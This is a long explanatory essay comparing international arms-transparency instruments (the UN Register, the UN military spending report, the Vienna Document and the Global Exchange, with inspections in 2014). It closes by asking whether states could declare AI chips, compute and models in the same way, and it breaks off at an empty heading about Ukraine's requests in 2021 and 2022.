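# Aggregate reporting of military holdings, and whether it could work for AI computing power and models

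## What a national declaration is and how much detail it can carry

States have told one another about their weapons and military budgets for decades, through the United Nations and through regional organisations in Europe and the Americas. They mostly exchange totals. A government with 300 battle tanks can tell other governments only that total. It can also list how many each brigade has and in which town, or let a foreign officer count them in person.

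In each case the government starts from a declaration, which is a state's statement to other states of what it holds, buys, sells or spends. This one covers holdings, meaning the weapons in the armed forces' inventory, not those the state imports or exports. A government that gives only the figure of 300 is using aggregate reporting, which means declaring one total per category with no breakdown by unit, site, type or programme. The foreign officer's count is a form of verification, in which others check whether a declaration is correct and complete.

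A declaration is correct if everything on it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs on it is missing. An officer can confirm that a list of 300 tanks is correct by visiting every barracks on it and counting the tanks. But if the army keeps another 50 in a warehouse that is not on the list, those visits will not reveal them.

Real returns have gaps of this kind. The United States declared to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary annual report on major weapons, that it had delivered 44 combat aircraft to seven countries in 2022. In *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Wezeman and Wezeman compared that return with other public records and found at least 17 more (12 for Qatar, 4 for South Korea and 1 for India). The return therefore left out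 more than a quarter of the known deliveries. The United States was probably not trying to conceal the missing aircraft, since they were on public record elsewhere, but a reader who had only the return could not have noticed the gap.

States exchange such figures as a confidence-building measure, an agreed step meant to reduce fear and misjudgement without limiting forces. A government that declares 300 tanks this year is free to buy 300 more next year. UNODA, the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs, expects openness to reduce ambiguity and tension between states, encourage restraint in buying and building arms, and give early warning of trouble. According to UNODA's *Military Expenditure*, the UN's form for reporting military budgets grew out of proposals to cut those budgets. The cuts never happened, but the form remained in use, and building confidence gradually became its main purpose.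 The subject is back on the UN's agenda. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the board is spending 2026 and 2027 on confidence-building measures and transparency.

### Levels of detail

The least a state can declare is a single national figure. This makes little sense for weapons, because adding tanks to submarines gives no useful total, but it works for money. The UN Report on Military Expenditures, the voluntary annual return on military budgets, accepts a single figure. UNODA (2026) offers governments a standardized form, a simplified form, a single-figure form and a nil form, and each government picks the one that suits its accounts. Ten years of single figures show an observer whether spending is rising and how it compares with the size of the economy, but not whether a rise paid for missiles or pensions. A nil report, which states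 that there is nothing to declare, lets outsiders distinguish a state with nothing from one that did not file.

A category total, such as 300 battle tanks, gives the size of a fleet and a rough balance against the neighbours. If the state declares every year, an observer can also do some bookkeeping:

tanks this year = tanks last year + newly built + imported − exported − scrapped or lost

If a state declares 300 tanks one year and 310 the next, and reports that 40 new ones entered service in between, then 30 have left the force, and other governments can ask where they went. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which range from North America to Central Asia, give each other most of the figures needed for this calculation. Under the OSCE's *Global Exchange of Military Information* (1994), they declare their total holdings and how many items in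 each category entered service in the previous year through national production and through imports. The calculation is more likely to reveal careless reporting than deceit, since a government that invents one figure can invent the others to match.

A category total doesn't show the quality of the weapons counted. The Organization of American States' *Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions* (1999) defines a battle tank by its mobility, its protection, a minimum weight of 16.5 tonnes and a high-velocity gun of at least 75 millimetres, so a tank built in the 1950s counts the same as a new one.

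Declaring holdings by type or model solves this problem. If a state declares that its 300 tanks are 220 old ones and 80 of the latest model, an observer can look up the gun, armour and range of each and judge what the fleet could do in a war. Existing instruments provide only part of this detail. In the Global Exchange, states give numbers by category and, separately, the name, general characteristics and photographs of every type they own. A reader therefore learns that the 300 tanks include a new model, and what it looks like, but not whether the army has five of them or 250. The Inter-American convention makes "type" compulsory and "designation and model" optional, but it does not define type, so a state could apparently comply by writing "frigate" without giving the class.

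Once a declaration gives unit and location, it starts to show what an army is set up to do. If 120 of the tanks sit with two brigades an hour from the border, a neighbour can estimate how much warning it would have of an attack. It can also check the claim against a satellite photograph of the place, and notice when the tanks leave. The Global Exchange again gives less detail than this. States give the exact location of land force headquarters down to the division, but they break down weapons in their home land forces only to the level of an army, a much larger formation. Other states therefore cannot tell how many tanks a division has, even though they know where its headquarters is. Air force and navy weapons are broken down only by service, and those of troops abroad only by service and region.

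The most detailed declaration would list every item individually, such as each tank by serial number. An observer could then follow one tank from factory to scrapyard, and an inspector could tell whether a tank in one garrison today is the same one that was in another yesterday. None of the main international instruments includes this level of detail.

States can agree to exchange detailed declarations without allowing anyone to verify them. The members of the OSCE came close to this in 1994, when they agreed that the Global Exchange "will not be subject to limitations, constraints or verification". They may only ask each other for clarification. Verification does depend on detail, however, because inspectors need to know where to look. If a state declared only a national total of 300 tanks, an inspector would have to search the whole country to confirm it.

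### Six instruments compared

Six multilateral instruments collect such declarations, and they differ in how firmly they bind governments. The two UN reports are voluntary. The OSCE's two exchanges are politically binding, meaning that governments have committed themselves to each other without signing a treaty. The Inter-American convention and *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013), which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, are treaties that legally bind the states that join them.

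| Instrument | Year | Legal force | What states report | Level of detail | Public? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | 1991 | Voluntary | Imports and exports; holdings and national production by invitation | Category total | Yes | No |
| UN Report on Military Expenditures | 1980 | Voluntary | Military spending | Single figure, or budget lines | Yes | No official check |
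| Vienna Document | 1990, last updated 2011 | Politically binding | Forces, personnel, major weapons, plans, budgets | Unit and location | No | Yes, other states inspect |
| Global Exchange of Military Information | 1994 | Politically binding | Worldwide holdings, personnel, weapons new in service | Category totals by large command or service; types described | Goes to participating states | No; states may ask for clarification |
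| Inter-American convention | 1999 | Treaty | Imports, exports, new acquisitions | Quantity and type; model optional | Goes to parties | No; parties may consult |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2013 | Treaty | Authorised or actual exports and imports | Left open; the content of a Register return will do | Goes to parties | No |

Only the two OSCE exchanges oblige states to declare the weapons they already have. The Arms Trade Treaty covers trade. The Inter-American convention also covers weapons made at home, but it too records weapons as they are acquired, and a list of acquisitions doesn't show a state's total holdings without a figure for its starting stock. The Register invites data on holdings from "states in a position to do so", wording that Wezeman and Wezeman read as a lower level of commitment. Of the 70 states that filed a return for 2022, only 12 included their holdings and 4 included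 purchases from national production.

The Register is therefore weaker evidence about the reporting of holdings than its fame suggests. Participation fell from more than 110 states a year in the early 2000s to 41 in 2021. It has since partly recovered, and UNODA (2026) counted 75 returns in 2025.

The Vienna Document is the main example of states deciding that they needed more than national totals, though people sometimes mistakenly cite it as a precedent for declaring totals. According to the OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*, participating states exchange data on their forces every December and must accept up to three inspections of military sites a year, with some sensitive areas off limits.

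The table also shows a trade-off between detail and publicity. The UN puts returns to its two voluntary instruments online, and those returns rarely go beyond totals. The unit-level data of the Vienna Document stay among the governments that supply them. This is probably because a government will show a neighbour where its brigades are if the neighbour does the same, but has no such reason to show everyone else. Publication does let outsiders do some checking for free, and UNODA's *Military Expenditures* gives this as a reason for putting the budget figures online.

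### Why governments prefer totals

One reason for a state to report only a total is secrecy. The Arms Trade Treaty lets states leave "commercially sensitive or national security information" out of their annual reports. Another is vulnerability, since an enemy could use a list of depots with coordinates to choose targets in a war, but could not do so with a total. More detailed reports also take more staff time, and even simple reporting can be a burden. Wezeman and Wezeman report that the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, filed nothing with the Register in 2022 because of staffing problems. UNODA writes of "reporting fatigue", and parties to the Arms Trade Treaty can now tick a box to have their treaty report reused as the basis for a Register return. Other governments still want the detail, because a confidence-building measure is supposed to calm specific fears. A neighbour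 worries about the brigades across the river or the new missile that can reach its capital, and a national total can be the same whether or not those fears are justified. A total also gives the neighbour very little to test, and a statement that nobody can test may be worth little if lying has no consequences.

### The same question for AI

Governments increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence as a matter of national security, but it is hard to tell how much of it another country has. Declarations of tanks and aircraft are meant to reduce this kind of uncertainty, which raises the question of whether states could declare their AI capacity in the same way. Four terms are needed to describe what they would declare. A model is a very large set of numbers, together with the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run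 is the long computation that sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against examples until the outputs are good. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Compute is computing power, measured either as a stock (the operations per second that a set of chips can perform) or as use (the total operations performed, for instance in one training run).

None of the six instruments has a category for any of these. If a defence ministry bought 50,000 AI chips, the purchase would not appear in the Register. It would slightly increase a figure in the UN spending report, if the ministry reported its spending.

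These levels of detail carry over fairly easily to chips. A state could declare a single figure for all its computing power, its total number of AI chips, the number of each chip model, the chips in each data centre, or every chip by serial number. The levels are harder to apply to AI models, because a model is a file that can be stored in several places at once or moved abroad within hours. Ownership also differs. The army owns the tanks in a national total and can count them, whereas companies own most AI chips. A single chip can also translate films and pick out targets for an air force on the same day.

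## Totals by weapon category and by budget line

The UN Register of Conventional Arms and the UN spending report are the purest examples of aggregate reporting. They are cheap to run because nobody inspects anything. In 1992, UN officials estimated that the Register would need three extra staff, at $228,000 a year. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reprints the estimate in its study of the Register's first year. But the usefulness of both reports depends heavily on what the numbers cover, and governments have argued about that from the beginning.

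### How the Register began

The Register grew out of the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq invaded Kuwait with an army equipped almost entirely from abroad, and many governments concluded that they should have paid more attention to the sales. They thought that if Iraq and its suppliers had been reporting, other states might have seen the danger and acted. SIPRI was sceptical, because Iraq's neighbours and the major powers had already known a good deal about its weapons and had done little to stop the deliveries.

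Before governments agreed on a register, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council began talks in July 1991 on restraining arms sales that might destabilize a region. These five countries had been the world's leading arms exporters for most of the 1980s. The talks stalled, partly because the five could not agree on how to identify such a sale before the weapons arrived. A register avoids this problem because governments report only what they have already delivered, and nobody has to judge whether a sale is destabilizing. The League of Nations had already published the value of countries' arms imports and exports from 1925 to 1938.

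The European Community and Japan proposed a register of arms transfers, covering only imports and exports. Several developing countries resisted. Such a register would list every tank an army buys abroad but none that it gets from factories at home. In November 1991 one delegation, apparently Egypt's, proposed the amendments set out in the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1991). The amendments would have included production and stockpiles from the start and asked experts to work out how to add weapons of mass destruction. They would also have weakened the request for trade data, so that governments were only invited to supply all of it.

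The compromise was the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), usually known as resolution 46/36 L. It set up a register of the arms trade, allowed states to volunteer data on holdings and production, and postponed the question of equal treatment. It passed that December by 150 votes to none. Cuba and Iraq abstained, and China and Syria did not take part.

### What a return contains

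The Register has seven categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and missile launchers. Diplomats picked weapons that an army would need for a surprise attack or a large offensive, and that are fairly easy to identify and count. The first five categories closely follow a 1990 treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. States do not report prices, and the Register does not count spare parts or upgrade kits, although these can make an old fleet much more dangerous.

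Governments report their arms trade on a standard form, which the United Nations (2001) explains in an information booklet. Column A gives the weapon category. Column B names the other country, which is the importer on an export form and the exporter on an import form. Column C gives the number of items transferred in the previous calendar year. Column D is for the country of origin, if it is not the exporter, and column E is for any place where the weapon stopped on the way, for instance to have missiles fitted to an aircraft. Governments may use the last column, "Remarks", to give the model and add comments, or leave it blank. The United Kingdom once used it to explain that it had exported obsolete equipment for museums.

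Three real entries, which Chalmers and Greene (1997), in *Developing the UN Register*, and the journal Disarmament Diplomacy describe, show how much depends on that last column:

| Return | Category (A) | Other country (B) | Number (C) | Type given in remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, imports in 1996 | Combat aircraft | Russia | 22 | Su-27 |
| United States, exports in 1997 | Missiles and launchers | South Korea | 344 in all | 40 AIM-7, 190 AIM-120, 66 AGM-88, 42 Harpoon-type missiles, 6 other items |
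| United Kingdom, exports in 1997 | Missiles and launchers | United Arab Emirates | 338 | None |

The American and British totals are almost the same. But the American return names the models, so a reader can look them up and learn that South Korea received 230 missiles for shooting down aircraft, 66 for attacking radars and 42 for sinking ships. The British return doesn't identify which weapons in the category made up its 338 items.

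Missiles are the worst case because governments add together things that have little in common. The United Nations' *Report on the Register of Conventional Arms* (1992) gives the example of a country that imports six launchers, 100 missiles for them and 500 missiles for other launchers, and enters the total as 606. SIPRI found real entries of this kind hard to interpret. The United States reported delivering 1,164 items to Turkey in 1992, which might have been long-range guided missiles but were probably mostly unguided rockets. Brazil reported selling 50,328 rockets to Saudi Arabia in the same year. If it had not named the models, a reader might have imagined an enormous missile force.

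The Register has no compulsory form for holdings, but most states that declare them use the same seven headings. Turkmenistan provided what is probably a real example, apparently by accident. For 1996 it reported exporting these weapons to Russia:

| Category | Number |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 530 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 543 |
| Large-calibre artillery | 54 |
| Combat aircraft | 134 |
| Attack helicopters | 10 |

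Russia reported receiving none of them. Chalmers and Greene suggest that Turkmenistan may have listed its whole inventory on the wrong form. If so, other governments learned the rough size of its army and air force, but not how old the tanks were, where they were based, or how many of the 134 aircraft could fly.

### Data that states are asked for and data they may offer

The UN General Assembly "calls upon" all states to report their arms imports and exports. It only "invites" them to add "available background information" about their holdings and about procurement through national production, meaning weapons their armed forces obtain from domestic factories. Neither request is legally binding, but diplomats treat the difference in wording as real, so not reporting holdings is a less serious omission than not reporting trade.

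States report trade on the standard form, and the UN publishes the data. They may submit data on holdings and production in any form. According to the United Nations booklet, they may also ask for the data on holdings and production not to be published.

A country that builds its own weapons can therefore do everything the General Assembly asks and reveal very little. Suppose one country builds 200 tanks a year for its own army and neither imports nor exports weapons, while its neighbour buys 20 tanks from abroad. The neighbour reports 20 tanks, and the first country can honestly file a nil report. China's return for 1996 listed the 22 fighters it bought from Russia, but China did not have to report any built in its own factories.

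UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade. This is a share of trade, not of all the weapons that armies acquire. The forces of countries with the largest arms industries depend least on imports, so the Register reveals the least about some of the strongest armed forces in the world.

Holdings also lack the one check built into the Register. An exported tank should appear in both the seller's and the buyer's returns, so a government that hides a sale risks being contradicted by the other's return. No second government has to report a tank that goes from a domestic factory to a domestic barracks, so even if states declared their production and holdings every year, readers would have no second return to check the figures against.

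### Why holdings never got equal status

The 1991 resolution treated this arrangement as temporary. Governments were to supply background information "pending the expansion of the Register", and a group of government experts was to look at the matter in 1994. In 1993 SIPRI wrongly thought that expansion was more or less settled and only the details remained open.

Deciding what to count was difficult. The panel that designed the Register's procedures in 1992 asked whether "holdings" should include the weapons of coastguards, reserves and paramilitary police, and how to treat tanks in storage, aircraft waiting to be scrapped and museum pieces. For national production, it asked whether to count weapons made under a foreign licence or assembled from imported parts. The trade form avoids most of these questions because both governments know when a sale between them takes place.

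The main disagreement, though, was political. *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Kervers 1998) gives the best account. Kervers was the Dutch member of the 1997 expert group and supported expansion, so he is not neutral, but he gives his opponents' reasons in some detail. The 1994 group accepted the principle of early expansion but could not agree to put holdings and production on the same basis as trade. Several countries feared for their security. Some Western delegations then turned down compromises because they thought a weak version would be hard to improve later.

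In 1991 developing countries demanded reporting of holdings and production, and most of the major arms producers resisted it. By 1997 the two sides had largely switched positions. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany were among 14 countries whose experts supported such reporting without conditions. The security objections now came mainly from the non-Western nuclear powers, Russia and China, and from members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Western governments probably had less to lose by then, since they already published much of this information or exchanged it with one another.

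Some opponents doubted the idea behind the Register, that openness makes states more secure. This is not an unreasonable position for a government that believes its army is weaker than its neighbour's, since the neighbour may be more cautious if it is unsure. There were also more specific worries. At a workshop in Tokyo in 1993, the Australian government listed information that most defence ministries would refuse to share, and SIPRI reports that the list included stocks of sensitive items such as missiles. A full return on holdings would include missile stocks, in the seventh category.

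Kervers replied that category totals, without types or models, reveal too little to endanger anyone. He is probably right about most countries, but a worried neighbour would also learn little from such totals, which weakens his case for reporting them. His better argument is that several years of data on trade, production and holdings together would show whether a country was building up its forces. Trade data alone cannot show this for a country that makes its own weapons.

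Egypt objected for a different reason. It would not accept expansion unless the Register added an eighth category, for stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt and Iran argued that Middle Eastern countries stayed away from the Register because they suspected there were such weapons in the region. Egypt told the United Nations in 1997 that it supported the Register and its expansion, but that transparency should not stop at conventional arms. This argument has some merit, because if one country has many tanks and its rival is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, a list of tanks gives a misleading picture of which country is in danger.

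Supporters of expansion answered that other treaties already dealt with these weapons, and that listing nuclear weapons in a UN register might make them seem legitimate. Kervers also doubted that an eighth category would produce much information, given the politics of the region. Chalmers and Greene pointed out that Egypt had not filed a return since the Register's first year, so a concession might not bring it back.

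Experts offered several compromises in 1997. Italy had proposed including both holdings and production. Poland suggested adding only production, Australia suggested letting each state decide how much detail to give, and Japan suggested keeping the data voluntary but collecting them on a standard form. None of these satisfied the opponents, and since the group worked by consensus, a minority could block them. The group did agree that the UN would publish whatever background data states chose to send. Chalmers and Greene hoped that this would gradually make reporting holdings an informal norm.

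The next two expert groups reported that more states were volunteering such data (United Nations 2000, 2003), but the growth did not last. For 2001, 31 states declared their holdings, and most of the states that sent background data gave models and types as well as totals. For 2022, 12 states included holdings.

The same two groups again failed to change the rules. In 2000 some experts proposed starting with national production, as Poland had. In 2003 the group considered offering states a sample form for production, but it could not agree on equal status for either production or holdings. It was also unsure whether a more demanding Register would attract states or drive them away. It did agree to add smaller artillery and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles to the weapon categories, but it left several other proposed changes, such as counting smaller warships, for the next review. UNODA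 still says that states "may also provide" data on holdings and national production.

### The UN spending report

The UN spending report goes back to 1973, when the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent and give part of the savings to poor countries as aid. The General Assembly backed the idea, but it was unclear what a 10 per cent cut would mean. The Soviet government published a single figure for defence, and Western governments believed that much of its military spending was hidden elsewhere in the state budget.

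Through the rest of the 1970s, groups of experts studied how to compare military budgets and how one government might verify that another had cut its own. They had to decide what counted as military, since countries treat pensions, border guards and research in civilian ministries differently. They also had to account for differences in prices and wages. An army of 500,000 conscripts who each receive $1,000 a year costs $0.5 billion in wages, while an army of 500,000 volunteers at $40,000 each costs $20 billion. The second wage bill is 40 times as large for an army of the same size. Inflation also makes budgets hard to compare over time, because a budget can rise while buying less.

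The experts proposed a large table in which every government would enter its spending under the same headings. The UN tested it with a group of volunteer governments, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 1980. Further expert groups worked on price comparisons during the 1980s. A common table makes budgets easier to compare, but it does not show that the entries are true. To check them, governments would have needed access to one another's accounts, which they never agreed to give.

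The original form is so detailed because its designers wanted to detect when a government cut one budget line and moved the money to another. Once the purpose shifted to building confidence, a rough picture was often enough, and the UN added shorter forms that more governments might be willing to fill in.

| Form | What a government enters | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized | Dozens of types of cost, divided among the branches of the armed forces | For example, how much the navy spent on ships or the air force on missiles |
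| Simplified | Four types of cost for land, naval, air and other forces | Whether the money goes on wages, running costs, equipment or research, and in which service |
| Single figure | Total military spending | The size of the budget and whether it is growing |
| Nil | A statement that there was no military spending | That the country has nothing to report and did not simply fail to reply |

Here is the simplified form as an imaginary country might fill it in, in billions of dollars:

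| | Land | Naval | Air | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Operations and maintenance | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Procurement and construction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Research and development | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Total | 7.8 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 20.0 |

The single-figure form would contain only the total, 20.0. The table also shows that the country spends a tenth of its military budget on research and that the air force gets the largest share of the research money. If the air force's research figure rose from 0.9 to 1.8 the next year, other governments would know that something had changed.

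They would not know what the $0.9 billion was for. It could pay for one secret bomber, 50 small projects, or a laboratory that tests engine parts. The standardized form helps only a little. It has separate lines for buying aircraft, missiles, ships, armoured vehicles and other equipment, but only two for research and development. One covers basic and applied research, and the other covers development, testing and evaluation, so the money spent on designing a new missile is combined with spending on other projects. The form therefore gives the least detail about weapons that do not exist yet, which are often the ones other countries most want to know about.

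### Two different forces with the same returns

Two hypothetical countries, Arden and Borland, both declare their holdings to the Register by category. They count honestly and happen to report the same seven numbers.

| Category | Both declare | What Arden has | What Borland has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 300 | New tanks with full crews | Tanks from the 1960s, half of them in storage |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 600 | Fighting vehicles with cannon and anti-tank missiles | Lightly armoured troop carriers |
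| Large-calibre artillery | 200 | Self-propelled guns | Towed guns and mortars |
| Combat aircraft | 100 | Modern fighters | Armed training aircraft |
| Attack helicopters | 30 | New helicopters that can fight at night | Old helicopters that cannot |
| Warships | 12 | Submarines and destroyers | Large patrol ships |
| Missiles and launchers | 606 | 106 launchers and 500 missiles that reach 300 kilometres | 6 launchers and 600 rockets that reach 30 kilometres |

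Arden could invade a neighbour and Borland would struggle to defend itself, but their trade returns are also the same. Both filed nil reports because neither imported or exported any weapons. Arden builds its own, and Borland could not afford to import any.

Both countries also submitted the spending table above, with identical figures. Arden's $8 billion for personnel pays 100,000 professional soldiers an average of $80,000 each, while Borland's pays 800,000 soldiers $10,000 each. The Register does not count soldiers, so it would not show this difference. Under procurement and construction, Arden's air force spent its $2 billion on 20 new fighters to replace older ones, while Borland's spent the same amount on runways and hangars. Arden's air force spent its $0.9 billion research budget on software that lets a group of drones find and attack targets without a pilot. Borland's spent the same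 amount on new wings and radars to keep its old aircraft flying for another ten years.

Some of these differences would show if the two governments reported a little more detail. The names of the tank models would distinguish the two armies, and the standardized spending form has separate lines for aircraft and construction. The form would not distinguish the research programmes if both countries divided their money the same way between early research and later development. Arden's drones would not affect its returns until the air force began to buy them, and then they would appear only as a larger figure for aircraft.

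## Unit-by-unit exchange with inspections

When the Cold War ended, the governments of Europe and North America wanted more than totals. Since 1990, the members of the OSCE and its predecessor have used the Vienna Document to exchange data on individual military units and to send officers to inspect them. If Arden and Borland took part, each would know which models of tank the other had and in which towns. The data would also show Borland's 800,000 soldiers next to Arden's 100,000. Arden's drone research would probably stay hidden, because the data cover only weapons that units already have.

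### What governments hand over each December

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), the latest version, asks each government to list its land and air combat units down to the brigade or regiment, which usually has a few thousand soldiers. An entry for an imaginary brigade would look roughly like this:

| What the government states | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | 4th Tank Brigade |
| Reports to | 2nd Army Corps |
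| Status | Active |
| Peacetime location | A named town, with coordinates |
| Authorised peacetime strength | 2,800 soldiers |
| Battle tanks | 90, all of one named model |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60 of one model, 40 of another |
| Large-calibre artillery | 36 self-propelled guns |

Anyone with the whole list can add up the entries to get a total for the area it covers, but can't work out the figures for each brigade from a total alone. The authorised strength is the number of soldiers a brigade is supposed to have, and the real number may be much lower. Governments also share their defence plans and budgets during the year and must show one another new types of weapon, but they don't make any of this public.

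In *Rüstungskontrolle und militärische Transparenz im Ukraine-Konflikt* (2014), the German arms control researcher Wolfgang Richter describes several gaps in the list. It covers active combat forces but not headquarters and supply troops, militias, or the armed units of interior ministries. It also covers only part of the OSCE's territory, leaving out North America, the Asian part of Russia, and Mongolia. An American brigade in Germany is on the list, but one in Texas is not, and neither is a Russian brigade in Siberia, although it could travel to Europe by rail.

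### Evaluation visits and inspections

Foreign officers can check the data in two ways. On an evaluation visit, they test whether the declaration is correct by going to a listed unit and checking its location and weapons against what the government declared. On an inspection, they go to an area and look for military activity. They may find troops that nobody told them about, so an inspection gives them at least a small chance of discovering that a declaration is incomplete.

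States have to accept only a few evaluation visits and inspections each year. According to Richter, the annual quotas are one evaluation visit for every 60 declared units and three inspections for every country regardless of size, so Luxembourg has to accept as many inspections as Russia. In 2014 Russia's quota was two visits and three inspections, which meant the rest of the OSCE could check one of the largest armies in the world only five times that year. Each team has three or four members and gets between 12 and 48 hours.

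Such small quotas are a reasonable defence against large-scale falsification but a poor one against a single false entry. Suppose a government declares 120 units, which gives it a quota of two visits a year, and the visitors choose units at random. If the government has lied about one unit, the visitors have a 1 in 60 chance of going there in a given year. If it has lied about 36, the chance that at least one visit reaches a false entry is about 51 per cent. In practice visitors do better, since they can pick units that already look suspicious on satellite photographs.

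A visit can be useful even when every figure on the list is true. Richter points out that visitors can judge how far a country has mobilised by seeing how ready a unit is to fight, whether it is at its home base, and whether troops from elsewhere have moved in.

### Rules for exercises and for asking questions

An army planning a surprise attack has to gather its troops first, and an exercise gives it an excuse to do so. The Vienna Document therefore has rules for exercises as well as for units. They date from a time when NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact held very large manoeuvres and each side worried that the other's might turn into an invasion. A rule applies to any exercise that reaches at least one of the figures in the row. The figures come from Richter and from Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis* (2014).

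| Troops | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 250 | 500 | 250 | Tell other states 42 days ahead |
| 13,000 | 300 | 500 | 250 | Invite observers; at most six such exercises a year |
| 25,000 | 400 | 800 | 400 | At most three a year |
| 40,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 900 | At most one every three years |

Landings from the sea or air fall under the rules at 3,000 to 3,500 troops, presumably because they are harder to defend against. However, the government does not have to give 42 days' notice if a commander orders an exercise without warning the troops, to test how fast they react.

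Under paragraph 16 in Chapter III of the document, a state can ask another to explain any unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activity away from its troops' normal bases. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the first state can call a meeting with it, which other states may join, and then a meeting of all the members. Chapter III gives no state the right to enter another without its consent, but paragraph 18 encourages states to invite foreign officers to visit and see that there is nothing to fear. The OSCE's *Ukraine requests continuation of visit by unarmed personnel* (2014) reprints the paragraph, which leaves the arrangements "at the discretion of the host State".

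### The Global Exchange

The Global Exchange of Military Information covers conventional forces worldwide, so its totals include the brigades in Texas and Siberia. They also include the warships and submarines that the Vienna Document's unit lists omit.

The Global Exchange provides more information about personnel. Under the text published by the OSCE, governments report the numbers of conscripts and professional soldiers, the number of active-duty personnel at each rank, and the number of reservists called up since the last exchange. An unusually large call-up could be a sign of preparations for war.

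Governments can raise doubts about a figure at a yearly review meeting, but the agreement rules out verification. Governments that had already accepted inspectors at home refused them here, probably because worldwide verification would have opened bases in the United States and the Russian Far East to inspection, which the Vienna Document does not cover.

Timing is also a problem. States have until 30 April to report their forces as they stood on 1 January. In 2014, Russian troops began to take over Crimea eight weeks after the 1 January reporting date, and Russia annexed it six weeks before the 30 April deadline.

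### Inspectors in Russia and Ukraine, 2014

On 26 February 2014 Russia announced an exercise with 38,000 soldiers. Rüdiger Lüdeking, who coordinated OSCE consultations on arms control that year, explains in *Military Confidence-Building and Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2015) how the exercise fitted the rules. Russia gave no advance notice because the troops themselves had had none. It invited no observers because it treated the exercise as several smaller ones, each below the limit. Three exercises of just under 13,000 soldiers each would have been enough to stay below it.

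Opinions differ on whether Russia broke the rules. In April, Brookings cited an estimate of 40,000 Russian troops near Ukraine's eastern border and noted that Russia had given no notice, although the number was far above the thresholds. Richter concluded that Russia had exploited a gap without formally violating the agreement. He is probably right about the text, because he takes account of the exceptions for alert exercises. On that reading, Ukraine had no right to advance warning of the 38,000 soldiers exercising in neighboring Russia.

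Three states used up Russia's inspection quota for 2014 in March. Latvia (Lithuania, according to Lüdeking) inspected the Russian border area next to it, Switzerland inspected training grounds near Moscow, and Ukraine inspected the regions of Belgorod and Kursk, near its own border. None of them found a breach. Other states had already used both evaluation visits, so no state had a right to inspect anything in Russia under the Vienna Document for the remaining nine months of the year. Russia refused to accept extra inspections voluntarily.

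The inspectors found no breach in the same month that Russia annexed Crimea. They were judging only whether the activity they saw complied with the agreement, and troops can comply while they wait for an order to cross the border.

Ukraine also used Chapter III. From late February it asked Russia several times to explain its activities, and Russia answered that they did not fall under the chapter. Ukraine then invited other states to visit its own territory, and 30 of them sent a joint team of 56 people. From 5 to 12 March the team tried to enter Crimea but got no further than the checkpoints on its administrative border. It then went to the south and east of Ukraine. According to Lüdeking, the mission still showed how serious the crisis was and noted the presence of Russian or pro-Russian forces in Crimea.

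Smaller teams continued to visit eastern Ukraine under a part of the agreement that allows extra visits between states that want them. On 25 April armed men captured a German-led team near Sloviansk and held it until 3 May. Ukraine's government had agreed to the visit, but the separatists did not recognise its authority and, as Richter notes, they tend to suspect such teams of spying for the other side. Schmidt, in *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management*, sees this as a general weakness of the European agreements. States wrote them for conflicts between states, but most new conflicts begin within a single state and often involve armed groups that have not signed any agreement. Visits continued elsewhere in Ukraine. An encyclopedia article, *Vienna Document*, counts 19 verification activities there by October 2014, involving 27 states.

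Governments learned more about Russia from observation flights. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, a separate agreement with 34 members, Western states and Ukraine made 25 flights over Russia between March and early September. The cameras could show objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to spot a concentration of tanks. Officers from both countries flew on each aircraft and received identical copies of the pictures, so neither side could say the other had invented them. They could still disagree about what the pictures meant, and Lüdeking mentions disputes over whether the flights showed Russian reinforcements near the border. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty.

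All this revealed far more than a total could have, since the number of tanks in the Russian army was probably almost the same on 1 April as on 1 February. Other governments learned from the inspections and flights what was in a particular place on a particular day, and from the visit to Crimea's border that someone did not want them to look. But inspectors could learn this only where they were allowed to go, and only for a day or two at a time.

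To close these gaps, Richter and Lüdeking both proposed changing the thresholds for exercises, raising the quotas, and obliging states to cooperate when a neighbour asks a question in a crisis. Lüdeking also suggested that a neutral body, such as the OSCE's secretariat, should be able to investigate. In 2019 Germany and 33 other states proposed a package of reforms. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), Russia rejected it outright. The agreement has therefore stayed as it was in 2011, apart from a few small additions.

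### Ukraine's requests in 2021 and 2022

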